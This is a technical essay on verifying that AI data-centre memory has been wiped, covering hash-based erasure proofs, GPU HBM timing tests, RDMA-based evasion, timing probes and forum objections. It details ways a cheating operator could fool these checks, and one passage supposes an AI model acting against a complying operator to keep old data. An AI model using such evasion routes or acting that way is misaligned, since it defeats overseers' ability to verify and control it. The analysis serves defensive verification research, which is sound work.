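The path of 65,536 hashes is 1.6 times as long as the budget. To rebuild a label in one millisecond, a cheater would have to finish a hash every 15 nanoseconds, compared with 24 at the measured speed. An operator might manage that with a faster processor or a circuit designed for this one function, and Cankaya assumes that the prover may be a government together with all its companies. Doubling the path to 131,072 hashes would double the margin and require only 12% more hashing.

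The budget also includes only one core's hashes, whereas the theorem of Bursuc and colleagues counts those of all cores, and 32 cores can compute 1.3 million before the deadline. Extra cores don't speed up the hashing along a path, so samdorey's budget is reasonable even though the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. To satisfy the theorem as written, the path would have to be 2,097,152 hashes long, which requires 69% more hashing. Accounting for the GPU would require an even longer path, because it can run far more hashes at once than the processor.

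Even then, the theorem guarantees a smaller share of a large memory than of a small one. If cheaters are allowed to guess, the pointers in the proof take up 47 of each label's 256 bits when there are 4.4 billion labels and 40,900 hashes, so the bound can't rule out a cheater hiding about 18% of the memory, or 24 of 130 GiB. Nobody has shown how a cheater could exploit this, and 64-byte labels would halve the loss. If the verifier sends random data instead, the loss is about half a GiB.

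Amodo Design compared several hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, because the protocol hashes many short inputs and designers usually optimise hash functions for long ones. On the H200, BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice. On the processor, two other functions were faster, and Amodo Design chose Dual-AES-PRF, which uses the processor's circuits for the AES cipher. Amodo Design will use Dual-AES-PRF for the RAM and the disks, and BLAKE3 for the HBM.

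According to samdorey, the function doesn't need to be cryptographically strong as long as it behaves like a random oracle, but that is a very demanding condition, and Dual-AES-PRF may not meet it. It is built from a MAC called CBC-MAC, whose security depends on a secret key, but here the prover must know the key to calculate the labels. Anyone who knows the key can run a CBC-MAC backwards to calculate a missing 16-byte block of the input from the output and the rest of the input. A cheater might then recover a discarded label from a later label that depends on it, instead of following the long path from the beginning. The function's name suggests that it combines two MACs, which would make this harder, since a 32-byte label takes up two blocks. The proof assumes that no such shortcut exists, so somebody would need to analyse the function before a verifier relied on it.

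Another reason to use two functions is that each runs faster on a different type of chip. samdorey argues that the GPU therefore can't help a cheater rebuild labels for the RAM, and the processor can't help with labels for the HBM. The argument depends on how quickly each chip computes one hash after another, not on how many it computes in total. For the HBM, it holds only if no processor in the machine can finish a BLAKE3 hash in less than about 31 nanoseconds. A verifier would have to measure the hash time on the actual hardware, using the fastest code available.

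### Checking the answers

The verifier also has to calculate the labels it asks for. With one graph for the whole memory, it might have to repeat the entire 61-hour calculation. If the memory is split into separate pieces, the verifier only has to calculate the ones it challenges. Each piece takes about 36 million hashes, or 0.9 seconds on one core.

samdorey had not yet calculated how many challenges a server needs, but the counting argument for a small memory gives an idea. Catching a cheater that is missing a thousandth of the fill, with a one in a thousand risk of failure, takes about 6,900 challenges. They would nearly all fall in different pieces, so the verifier would need about 1.7 hours on one core or three minutes on 32. To detect a single missing GiB in 15 terabytes, it would need about 96,500 challenges. Sending them one at a time would take just over a minute and a half, but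 calculating the answers would keep 32 cores busy for about 45 minutes.

The verifier can do this work while the prover is filling its memory, or beforehand. It must then choose its challenges early and keep them secret, because a prover that knew them would need to store only the requested labels.

### The disks

Amodo Design tested write speed on a 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second. The drive reached that speed at first, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and then fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Drives of this kind use a small part of their space, around 30 gigabytes, as a fast cache and can't write as fast to the rest. Writing the whole terabyte took about 1 hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second.

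At 160 MiB per second, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 tray would take almost 25 hours, so samdorey estimates over 24 hours. This estimate uses the speed of one drive and assumes that the machine writes to its drives one after another. Writing to all of them at once could divide the time by the number of drives, and newer drives probably slow down less. At 8,500 megabytes per second, the low end of samdorey's range for current drives, writing 15 terabytes would take half an hour, though the test shows that a drive can fall far short of its advertised speed.

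Faster drives would not be enough, because the prover also has to calculate the labels. At the measured hash speed and a path length of 65,536, 32 cores produce only about 73 MiB of fill per second, less than half of what the slow drive could write, so filling 15 terabytes would take about 55 hours. The drive initially accepted data about 50 times as fast as this, so the test presumably used labels that were quicker to calculate. It therefore shows how fast the drive can write, not how long a secure wipe would take. A server with more cores would do better. By this calculation, hashing would already be the bottleneck, in which case samdorey suggests using the GPU to calculate the labels for the disks.

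The length of a wipe limits how often an operator could do one. Cankaya expects an agreement to be acceptable only if verification costs less than 10% of the value of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If the same limits apply to lost computing time, an operator could do a 43-minute wipe every three days within the 1% limit. A 25-hour wipe would be possible only about every 100 days, which would leave time for a lot of undeclared work between wipes.

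One of samdorey's ideas for further work is to wipe only part of each system at a time. This would save time, but a cheater could move its data to the parts not being wiped unless something else stopped it. Another idea is to keep the disks outside the trays. The trays would then contain only volatile memory, and the operator could reload approved software and weights after each wipe.

A tray without disks might not need a timed proof. If the verifier has guards or inspectors on site, as Cankaya's system does, they could cut the tray's power and wait. RAM loses its contents within seconds or minutes, although cold can preserve them for longer. The verifier would have to be sure that the power was off and that the tray contained no battery or hidden storage. With a timed proof, no one has to see the power go off, but the verifier has to know how much memory there is.

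### What remains unwiped

On a server, the erasing program, the operating system, the drivers and some keys must all survive the wipe. The GPU drivers are a particular problem because the program needs them to fill the HBM, and samdorey says that reducing their size will take more work. A minimal version of Linux would leave an estimated total of less than 1 GiB unwiped. That figure is a goal for a system that Amodo Design has not yet built, and the measured result comes from a Raspberry Pi, which needed no GPU drivers.

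One GiB could hold a model with about 540 million weights at two bytes each, or 2.1 billion weights at four bits each. It could also hold about 180 million words of uncompressed text. That is too small for the weights of a leading model, but large enough for a compact model, a set of changes to a larger one or a valuable part of a training dataset. A cheater couldn't use quite all of it, because some software has to remain to answer the challenges. But a cheater with about 130 servers could split a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, hide one piece on each server and reassemble the model after the wipe.

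The verifier could reduce this risk by also asking for random parts of the software that is supposed to remain. This check is weaker than a challenge about the fill because programs are compressible. A cheater could compress the software and use the freed space, as long as it could decompress the requested part within a millisecond.

The estimate of 1 GiB can apply only to memory that the machine's software can address. Drives also have the spare flash that Chandramouli and Hibbard describe, which an ordinary fill doesn't reach. If the drives in a GB200 tray had the same proportion of spare capacity as the one in their example, 15 terabytes of accessible storage would come with about 2 terabytes of spare flash, enough for a trillion weights at two bytes each. To use this space, an operator would probably have to change the drives' internal software, which a government or a large company might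 well be able to do.

Other equipment in the data centre also has memory. samdorey mentions the switches that connect the servers, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe them.

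## Detecting by delay whether data sits in a GPU's own memory

In Amodo Design's wipe, the verifier asks for one label at a time, and the design assumes that each answer takes at most a millisecond. On a connection with several milliseconds of jitter, honest servers would often miss that deadline. The verifier could instead ask for one long computation that reads most of the fill. If the prover has moved the fill somewhere slower, every read takes a little longer, and the small delays can add up to more than the jitter.

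In *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues used a similar idea on cloud storage. They timed how long a server took to return a whole collection of file blocks, because a server that had put the blocks on too few drives would need longer to read them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the HBM of Nvidia's H100 GPU. They aim to detect whether an operator is using a GPU for undeclared work, even if the operator controls both the server and the GPU. Three of their four tests measure computing power and have to keep the GPU busy. The fourth fills most of the GPU's memory with random data and periodically checks that the data is still there, much as a PoSE does.

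### How the test works

The verifier first places a random dataset (60 gigabytes in the main experiment) in the GPU's HBM. It then waits a random time of up to two minutes and sends a batch of nonces, random numbers used only once. The server's network card writes the nonces into the GPU's memory by remote direct memory access (RDMA), bypassing the main processor.

The GPU now has to work through the dataset in two steps. First, it scans the data and combines each block with a pseudorandom mask calculated with the hash function BLAKE2b. It then runs many copies of Argon2id, a password-hashing function designed to use a lot of memory. Each copy has 1 MiB of working space, and where it reads next depends on what it has calculated so far, so the GPU can't fetch the right data in advance. Finally, the GPU hashes all the results into a single digest and returns it.

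The verifier checks the digest against its own copy of the dataset. The design also records the GPU's reported running time, but a verifier who distrusts the operator should ignore that figure because the operator's software supplies it.

The verifier should send the dataset itself rather than a seed. An honest GPU already calculates a mask as long as the dataset each time it answers. If the dataset were expanded from a seed with the same hash function, a cheater could regenerate it with roughly as much computation as a second masking pass. Sending 60 gigabytes takes only 1.2 seconds at 400 gigabits per second.

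The random waiting time is meant to stop a cheater from putting the dataset back just before a challenge. Monfared and colleagues draw it uniformly between zero and 120 seconds, and they found no practical advantage in other distributions. But a uniform wait makes the seconds just after a challenge the safest time to cheat. A cheater could keep a copy of the dataset elsewhere and use the HBM for something else during the first ten seconds after each answer. The chance of a new challenge arriving in that time is 10/120, or 8%, so the verifier has a 58% chance of catching the cheater within ten attempts. With exponentially distributed waits of the same average length, these chances would rise to 15% and 81%.

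### The measured gap and the predicted one

Monfared and colleagues ran the test with the dataset in HBM and again with it in host memory, the ordinary RAM attached to the server's main processor. In the second case, the GPU had to read the data over the PCIe bus. Across 550 measurements with a 60-gigabyte dataset, response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds between the two cases, which the researchers call trivial to distinguish.

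They also give a formula for the gap,

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{S}{B},$$

where $S$ is the size of the dataset and $B$ is the bandwidth of the link. *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) measured 55 gigabytes per second from host to GPU over a fifth-generation PCIe link with 16 lanes, the kind that the H100 supports. At that speed the formula predicts a gap of 1.09 seconds, about three times the reported figure. Subtracting the time that an honest GPU needs to read the same data from HBM makes little difference. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading 60 gigabytes takes only 18 milliseconds.

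The wording may explain part of the discrepancy. "More than 350 milliseconds" could be the gap between the slowest run from HBM and the fastest run from host memory, in which case the averages would differ by more. The GPU could also hash some data while the rest is still arriving. But reading everything over PCIe takes at least 1.09 seconds, so this overlap would explain a gap of 350 milliseconds only if the honest run took about 0.74 seconds.

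The link may also have been faster than ordinary PCIe. By the formula, a 350-millisecond gap implies a bandwidth of about 170 gigabytes per second, far more than ordinary PCIe can carry. A label in one of the paper's plots mentions a card with 96 gigabytes of memory, whereas the standard H100 has 80. *Pie* (2024), a paper on using host memory to run language models, describes an Nvidia module with 96 gigabytes, the GH200. It joins a GPU of the H100's generation to a processor over a link that reaches 419 gigabytes per second towards the GPU. *Pie* also found that only accesses larger than 16 megabytes came close to full speed, so a test with small random reads might well reach only about 170 gigabytes per second. But Monfared and colleagues describe the slow path as PCIe, so this is a guess.

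Finally, the GPU may not have read the whole dataset. In 350 milliseconds, a PCIe link running at 55 gigabytes per second carries 19 gigabytes. The masking step should cover every block, but elsewhere the paper describes each probe as "a single hash over a fixed region of VRAM", the GPU's own memory. If that region were smaller than the dataset and the prover knew where it was, the prover could discard everything outside it. Before using the test as evidence of erasure, a verifier would have to establish that the GPU reads the whole dataset, for example by removing one gigabyte at a time from different places and checking that the answer arrives later each time.

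The dataset could also sit in places the experiment didn't cover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives NVLink, the H100's connection to neighbouring GPUs, a total bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, or 450 in each direction. The table compares the time needed to read 60 gigabytes once from each place at full speed.

| Location of the dataset | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read 60 GB |
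|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own HBM | 3,350 | 18 milliseconds |
| A neighbouring GPU, over NVLink | 450 | 133 milliseconds |
| Host memory on a GH200 | 419 | 143 milliseconds |
| Host memory, over PCIe | 55 | 1,091 milliseconds |

Monfared and colleagues expect the test to detect data moved over NVLink, but they measured the delay only for host memory. By these figures, a cheater who used a neighbouring GPU's HBM would answer only about 115 milliseconds later than normal. A deadline in the middle of the measured gap, 175 milliseconds after the normal answer, would let that cheater pass.

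### Running beside a language model and over a network

An operator is likely to have a model running on the GPU when a challenge arrives, so Monfared and colleagues repeated the test on the H100 alongside language models of several sizes. With the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, the dataset no longer fitted in HBM. Part of it spilled into the host's memory, and the answers arrived visibly later than with the smaller models. Even at four bits per weight, 72 billion weights take up 36 gigabytes, which is all the space the dataset would leave free on a 96-gigabyte card.

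In that run, the dataset was moved out of HBM to make room for the model. A cheating operator would instead keep the dataset in HBM and move the model's weights to the host. Monfared and colleagues argue that the resulting slowdown would deter this. For a model of 7 billion weights that serves one user, *Memory-Bound Inference* calculates a minimum of 4.2 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word), because the GPU has to read all 14 gigabytes of weights each time. Reading them over PCIe would take about 255 milliseconds, so the speed would drop from 238 tokens per second to about four. An operator who served many users at once could use each reading of the weights for all of them, and so lose less speed.

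The deterrent works only against operators who want to use the model during the test. An operator that has promised to delete some weights but secretly wants to keep them can leave them in the host's memory, pass every challenge and load them again later. To prevent this, the verifier would have to fill the host's memory and the disks at the same time, as in Amodo Design's plan for a full wipe. The dataset also leaves 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte card, enough for 10 billion weights at two bytes each.

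In the remote runs, the challenges and answers passed through the ordinary network of a Google Cloud virtual machine. A plot label lists 25 milliseconds and 1 millisecond for this network, presumably the average delay and its variation. The researchers could still clearly tell whether the dataset was in HBM, which is unsurprising if the gap between the two cases was hundreds of times the variation. Accessing the dataset shortly before the timed run, which they call pre-touching, made the answers faster but didn't hide the difference either.

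Monfared and colleagues don't turn these results into a working test. They leave the choice of thresholds for future work and report no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators and don't claim that they withstand every adversary. In the main experiment, they put the data in the slower memory themselves and did not try to disguise the delay.

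Even 550 runs without an error would not be enough for regular monitoring, because the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 180 (at 95% confidence). With waits averaging one minute between challenges, a GPU receives roughly 1,400 challenges a day, so that rate would mean about eight false alarms per GPU per day.

### Making a small delay larger than the jitter

Fetching one block from the host's memory takes the GPU about a microsecond, judging by the 500 nanoseconds messages took to cross the PCIe bus in the SAGE experiments. A millisecond of jitter would hide that delay in any single answer. Ordinary network timing is too coarse even for larger differences in location. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that round-trip times on three commercial clouds did not clearly show whether two virtual machines shared a physical machine.

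A long computation adds up many such delays but, as in Doku and Dinda's tests, incurs the jitter only once. If a cheater has moved a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the dataset, and the GPU reads everything once, the extra delay is about

$$D = \varepsilon S\left(\frac{1}{B}-\frac{1}{B_{\text{HBM}}}\right).$$

For host memory behind a 55-gigabyte-per-second link, $D$ is about 18 milliseconds per gigabyte moved. At the rate implied by the measured gap, $D$ is about 6 milliseconds per gigabyte. If one millisecond of network jitter were the only noise, the verifier could therefore notice a loss of between 60 and 170 megabytes.

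In practice the GPU's own speed also varies, especially when it is running a language model that competes for the same memory. If this could delay an honest answer by up to 50 milliseconds, the deadline would have to allow for it. A cheater could then move about 3 gigabytes to the host unnoticed at the PCIe rate, or 8 to 9 gigabytes at the measured rate. Reading the dataset several times would not help much, because the competition would slow each pass. A verifier could get a more precise result by requiring the operator to pause other work during the test.

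Another way to add up small delays is to make each read depend on the result of the one before, so that the processor has to wait for memory at every step. *PoSME* (2026) tested such a design on 17 processor platforms and found that the processors spent over 96% of the time waiting. This method is unsuitable for testing HBM, though, because GPUs reach their high bandwidth by making many reads at once and are slow at making them one after another. The same program took 14 to 19 times as long on GPUs with their own memory as on the host's processor. A cheater could therefore move the data to the host, let the processor do the work and answer sooner than an honest GPU. The comparison used only 64 MiB of data, part of which may have fitted in the processor's cache, so the difference could be smaller for a large dataset. Monfared and colleagues' test avoids the problem by relying on bandwidth,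 which is far higher for HBM than for the host's memory.

### Help from an identical GPU

A cheater who fetches the dataset piece by piece has to wait for every piece. But an accomplice with its own H100 can keep the dataset in HBM and do the whole computation there. The prover forwards the nonces and gets back one short digest. With $n$ for the network travel time and $f$ for the time to consult the accomplice, as before, and $T$ for the honest computing time, the answer takes

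- $n + T + D$ if the prover reads the dataset from slower memory
- $n + T + f$ if an identical GPU does the computation.

A larger dataset increases $D$ but leaves $f$ unchanged. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2018) measured delays of 7 to 9 microseconds between GPUs in the same server, on hardware older than the H100, which is negligible next to a gap of 350 milliseconds. The accomplice could also be far away, because a deadline 175 milliseconds after the normal answer would leave enough time for light to travel through optical fibre to a GPU 17,500 kilometres away and back.

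Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint to rule out help from other types of GPU. Different GPU models round numbers slightly differently, so a fixed series of calculations leaves small errors that are characteristic of the model. The GPU hashes these errors and uses the result as a key for masking the dataset. The prover therefore has to know what an H100 would have calculated, but doesn't have to use one for the test. If the calculations and their input stay the same, anyone with access to an H100 can work out the key once and copy it to a faster GPU, which might then finish before the honest one. The researchers acknowledge that the fingerprint is not a secure binding.

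The fingerprint can't distinguish two H100s, and Monfared and colleagues accept outsourcing to an identical GPU under their threat model. This is reasonable for monitoring GPU use. If every GPU has a different dataset, a GPU that answers for others has to give up 60 gigabytes of its own HBM for each one. An operator then gains nothing by shifting the load between monitored GPUs, although it could still use unmonitored ones. If the verifier gave all the GPUs the same dataset, one GPU could answer for dozens of others, because each would need less than about a second of its time every minute.

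The exception is much more damaging for verifying deletion, because the old weights can stay in the HBM of the GPU under test while another H100 computes the response. The verifier could fill the memory of every GPU in the data centre at once, but an H100 elsewhere could still help over any outside connection. Shortening the computation would reduce the variation in an honest GPU's timing, but it would also shrink the delay that reveals data in slow memory, and it would not lengthen the delay from using another H100. If that H100 were in the next rack, the delay would be around ten microseconds, and detecting it would still require a clock close to the server.

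## A timing probe beside the servers in a monitored data centre

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes putting that clock inside the data centre. Cankaya's working paper, dated June 2026, describes the system for which Amodo Design is developing its wipes. Each of the two rival states is the prover in its own buildings and the verifier in the other's. Timed questions about memory, which Cankaya calls "memory challenges", are an optional addition to the system's network taps.

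A verifier can use memory challenges to check that declared data, such as a model's weights, is really in the server by asking for part of it, or to check a full wipe, as in any PoSE. The first use leaves a loophole, because the operator can keep the declared data elsewhere and copy it into the server shortly before a challenge. Cankaya expects a full wipe to close this loophole, because the verifier's data fills the memory and leaves no room for the copy. A wipe is also easier to keep confidential, because the answers contain only the verifier's own data, whereas a check on declared weights has to use hashes to hide the weights from the verifier.

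Both uses depend on a guarded building. In Cankaya's plan, guards, cameras or sensors watch the outer perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cables on the verifier's equipment. Inspectors check random samples of other components. Each group of monitored servers may communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Without these controls, precise timing would prove nothing, because an operator could plug the probe into a different machine or run a hidden cable to an accomplice.

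### Response-time domains

The probe measures only how long the answer took, not where the block was stored, so Cankaya groups storage locations into "response-time domains". Two locations belong to the same domain if the difference between their delays is too small to measure from the probe's position. Two locations can therefore be in different domains for a probe at the server but in the same domain for a probe further away.

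Remote direct memory access (RDMA) makes this a serious problem in an AI data centre. It lets one machine read another's memory directly over the network, according to SemiAnalysis' *Remote direct memory access*. Data centres install RDMA equipment to make many servers work as one, and a cheating operator can use it to fetch missing parts of the fill. RDMA takes less than the ten microseconds that earlier examples allowed for help from the next rack.

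| Where the block is stored | Approximate time to read it |
|---|---|
| The server's own RAM | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's RAM, by RDMA | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| The server's own disk, if it is one of the fastest | 3 to 6 microseconds |
| The server's own disk, if it is an ordinary solid-state drive | about 100 microseconds |

Cankaya takes the figures in the first three rows from manufacturers and earlier measurements. The third row is for a drive that Intel advertised as the fastest of its kind.

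A probe that could only measure differences of ten microseconds or more would put the first three rows in one domain and the ordinary drive in another. It could detect that a server had moved its fill to a slow disk, but not to another server's RAM. To separate the first two rows, the probe has to measure differences of less than a microsecond.

### Why a deadline of one millisecond is too long

samdorey describes the deadline in Amodo Design's wipe as short enough to rule out both recomputing a block and retrieving it from another device. The published figures support only the first claim, since rebuilding a label would take about 1.6 milliseconds at the measured speed. In one millisecond a server could read from its neighbour 500 to 1,000 times in a row, and it needs only one read to answer a challenge. If the probe sits at the server, even an accomplice almost 100 kilometres away could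 help in time.

No choice of fill can prevent this. Cankaya therefore makes the whole wipe conditional on ruling out RDMA, either by measuring response times precisely enough to detect the extra read or by physically disconnecting the machines.

### Putting the probe at the server's own link

For the first remedy, Cankaya assumes the probe sits at the server's main network link, so the remaining noise comes mostly from the server's network card. If the software checks the card constantly, instead of waiting for the operating system to pass messages on, Cankaya expects jitter of tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. In one benchmark the draft cites, 99.9% of measurements fell within 80 nanoseconds of each other. Ordinary operating-system networking would add more jitter.

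In the notation used earlier, a working deadline requires $s + j < f$. At the slow end of Cankaya's ranges, reading local RAM takes $s = 0.2$ microseconds and the jitter is perhaps $j = 0.3$ microseconds. Fetching from a neighbour takes at least $f = 1$ microsecond. Honest answers therefore arrive within 0.5 microseconds of the shortest travel time and fetched ones at least 1 microsecond after it, so a deadline 0.75 microseconds after the shortest travel time separates them. Cankaya's estimate is a little more optimistic, with the extra delay about ten times the jitter.

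A cheater with a programmable network card could reduce the margin. Cankaya's estimate assumes that the challenged server receives the challenge and then requests the block from its neighbour, but the card might forward the challenge straight to the neighbour without involving its own server's processor or memory. That would save a trip over the server's internal PCIe bus, which took about half a microsecond in the SAGE experiments. In the example, fetched answers could then arrive after 0.5 microseconds, at the same time as the slowest honest ones. A test of the probe would have to include this attack, or the verifier would have to control which network cards the operator may use.

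The probe also has to be very close to the server. At 400 gigabits per second, a 1,500-byte network packet takes 30 nanoseconds to send. An answer that waits in a switch behind 33 such packets arrives a microsecond late, as late as if the server had fetched it. During a wipe, the server has no other work and its own link should be quiet, but the switches beyond that link may still carry other servers' traffic.

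Cankaya suggests that the network taps could double as probes, since they already need precise clocks, but two features of the plan would make this harder. First, the tapped link has an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, including messages encoded in packet timing. If the warden does this by changing the delays, it would also destroy the probe's measurement, so the probe would have to sit between the warden and the server. Second, the taps don't send timestamps to the verifier, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry secrets out of the building. The probe would therefore have to check each answer's arrival time against the deadline locally and report little more than a pass or a fail.

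Cankaya says that one probe per server would be expensive. The draft suggests one for each group of GPUs joined by NVLink, at an expected cost far below that of the monitored hardware, but it gives no price. Network taps are cheaper than probes mainly because there can be few of them. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre. A probe shared by a whole NVLink group might not be able to distinguish the memories within it, in which case the verifier would have to wipe them all together.

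No probe, however precise, can do the same for disks. An honest server needs at least three microseconds to read a block from even a very fast disk, whereas a cheating server can get the same block from its neighbour's RAM in one or two, so no deadline can pass the honest server and fail the cheating one. Storing a whole disk's fill in RAM would take up a lot of the neighbour's memory, but the cheater could use the neighbour's disk instead. Ordinary drives take about 100 microseconds to respond, so the extra microsecond or two needed to reach the neighbour would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation. A wipe that includes disks therefore needs the second remedy.

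### Disconnecting the machines and wiping them together

If the verifier cuts a group of servers off from all other machines and fills all their memory and disks at the same time, with different data for each server, they can't fetch any of the fill from outside the group. They can still fetch it from each other, but every block has to be stored somewhere in the group, so the counting argument for one memory applies to the group as a whole.

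This remedy also makes the one-millisecond deadline adequate, because the deadline now only has to rule out recomputation, not help from a neighbour. The verifier therefore doesn't need a probe that measures fractions of a microsecond.

The verifier needs more rounds of challenges as the group grows. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 0.8% of the 17 terabytes of memory and disk in one GB200 tray. To catch an operator who hides it there, the verifier needs about 840 rounds, with a one in a thousand risk of missing it. In a group of 100 trays, the same model takes up 0.008% of the space, and the verifier needs about 84,000 rounds. That is still about 840 per tray, and the rounds take less than a second if the verifier challenges the trays in parallel. Calculating the right answers takes much longer, as it does for a single server, unless the verifier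 uses a fill that it can regenerate one block at a time.

Cankaya's plan already divides the data centre into suitable groups. For servers that only run finished models, the monitored unit can be a pod of a few hundred AI chips. The fast connections between chips stay inside the pod, and only a slower, tapped link leaves it. For a wipe, the verifier could connect that link directly to its own probe, so that it carries only challenges and answers. Training needs more communication, so the unit may have to be as large as the whole training cluster. Wiping such a unit would stop all its work at once, for tens of minutes without disks and for hours with them.

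The disconnection has to cover more than the obvious cables, because a cheater might send data over the power lines or by radio. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That is probably enough for a timed wipe. A label has 256 bits, so receiving one at a kilobit per second takes about a quarter of a second, 250 times as long as the deadline allows. The deadline is therefore useful even in a group that the verifier has physically cut off, because without it the accomplice could send the missing labels slowly through a small leak.

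An extra footnote in the version that Cankaya posted on LessWrong, an online forum, describes tests that fill a whole device, including the GPU test of Monfared and colleagues, as "remote-auditable". This means that the verifier doesn't need a probe close to the memory. That is true within the device, because when its RAM and disks are all full, the verifier doesn't need to know which of them supplied a block. But another device could still answer in its place. A distant verifier would still have to rule out RDMA, as the main text requires, and would need somebody at the site to disconnect the cables.

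### What remains to be tested

To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had yet shown that a timing probe anywhere on a network could distinguish the contents of one server's memory from another's. The figures that support the idea come from separate measurements of memory, network cards and disks, not from testing a complete system against a cheater. Earlier experiments with timers close to the device, such as SAGE and TrustCheckpoints, distinguished faster memory from slower memory but did not test whether a neighbouring server could supply the answer.

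According to Cankaya, such a test would require timing answers from different kinds of memory with the probe at the server's network connection, behind a few switches, and on a PCIe port inside the server. A working probe would also need challenges that the operator can't predict and a secure way to report to the verifier. To check declared data during normal work, it would need a protocol that handles many kinds of data and lets most of that work continue.

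The draft also announces a paper called *Computational accounting*, "to be published soon". Cankaya describes its method as one in which the verifier fills all the RAM, HBM and caches with a stream of bytes, then requests the bytes at random positions under a deadline. The auditor sits on the network, much like a tap. Recomputation should not be a concern if the bytes are unpredictable, but help from a neighbouring machine would still be a concern. Neither the paper nor a demonstration of the probe appears to have been published by early December 2026.

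In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers clamped a probe to a GPU's power supply and used 23.4 hours of current recordings to look for hidden training. Such recordings can help show what a GPU is doing, but they are unlikely to reveal weights that sit unused in memory, which someone verifying deletion needs to find.

### Objections from the forum

The most relevant objection in the LessWrong discussion of Cankaya's draft concerns false alarms. The draft assumes that states will want to keep any cheating secret. Such a state is deterred if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. An imperfect test can then be enough, because a cheater has to escape detection at every wipe. If each wipe had a 10% chance of exposing the cheater, 20 wipes would have an 88% chance.

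False alarms could weaken a timing probe, a problem two commenters raised about AI systems that would inspect samples of the operator's work. One doubted that such systems would work if honest operators also set off alarms, because a cheater could then persuade the verifier to disregard them. The other added that a cheater might deliberately stay within the normal level of noise until the verifier got used to false alarms and began ignoring anomalies. The draft acknowledges that a failed check doesn't show why it failed. It calls for tests to find the typical false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but leaves the details open.

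Timing noise increases the number of rounds a probe needs. Suppose an honest server misses the deadline once in 1,000 rounds, and the verifier wants to detect a missing thousandth of the fill. If an honest server were never late, about 6,900 rounds would be enough. With the noise, it would almost certainly be late at least once in that many rounds, so the verifier has to tolerate some late answers. A cheater who fetches the missing blocks is late about twice as often as an honest server. To tell the two apart with an error rate of about one in a thousand either way, the verifier needs roughly 56,000 rounds and should accept up to 80 late answers. At a few microseconds per round, this still takes less than a second.

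The calculation requires knowing how often an honest server answers late, which the operator has a reason to exaggerate. The operator could delay some answers during calibration, then use the extra tolerance to cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a similar danger for its own method, in which an operator runs training while the verifier records what ordinary work looks like. Calibrating the probe on identical hardware that the verifier controls would reduce this risk.

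Another objection was that Cankaya's system relies on recomputing the operator's work exactly. The commenter argued that this would force operators to freeze or rebuild much of their software, and would drive serious work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that running a finished model usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them. A wipe avoids the technical part of the problem because a hash function gives the same result on every processor. But it interrupts the operator's work, so frequent wipes would also make unmonitored machines more attractive.

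An AI model might act against an operator who is trying to comply, and the risk of being caught later might not deter it. This is less of a problem for memory wipes than for the rest of the system, because a proof of secure erasure already treats all the software on a machine as potentially hostile. Under the protocol's assumptions, it makes no difference whether the operator or the model is trying to keep the old data.

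Cankaya expected future data centres to be large enough to make training across several of them mostly unnecessary. If states insisted on such training, the verifier could check random samples of the traffic between sites. That may be enough to detect training, which moves enormous amounts of data, but it could easily miss cheating during a wipe. A cheater who hides 1% of a server's fill and faces 1,000 challenges has to fetch only about ten labels, or 320 bytes. The verifier would therefore have to cut the links between sites or wipe both sites together.

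One commenter objected that the system fails if a state can build data centres that the other side doesn't know about, and wanted at least a way of tracking chips that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but had left it out of scope, and considered the solutions more political than technical. If the verifier has cut the connections, an unknown data centre can't help the servers fake a wipe, but it can still hold a copy of the weights.

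*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests two ways to track the chips. Inspectors could count them in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. States could begin doing this immediately. Alternatively, new chips, or processors added to existing ones, could prove their location by responding to servers around the world, which would time the responses. This would be distance bounding again, with a secret key in each chip to identify it. An operator who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

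## The same check across the public internet

A verifier who cannot place a probe in the data centre, or send anyone to unplug its cables, has to time the server from outside. Suppose the verifier measures an RTT of 40 milliseconds, with up to 10 milliseconds of jitter, to a rented cloud server that a company has promised to erase. Honest answers then take between 40 and 50 milliseconds, so the verifier has to set a deadline of about 50 milliseconds to accept them all. That is 50 times the RTT that samdorey assumed inside a data centre.

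### Delays to real clouds

An RTT of 40 milliseconds is realistic for a distant cloud region. *Aspen* (Qian, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping far-apart servers in agreement, measured RTTs between Google's 12 North American cloud regions by sending 600 pings (minimal timed messages) between each pair over ten minutes. The RTT between the Iowa and Las Vegas regions was 41.7 milliseconds.

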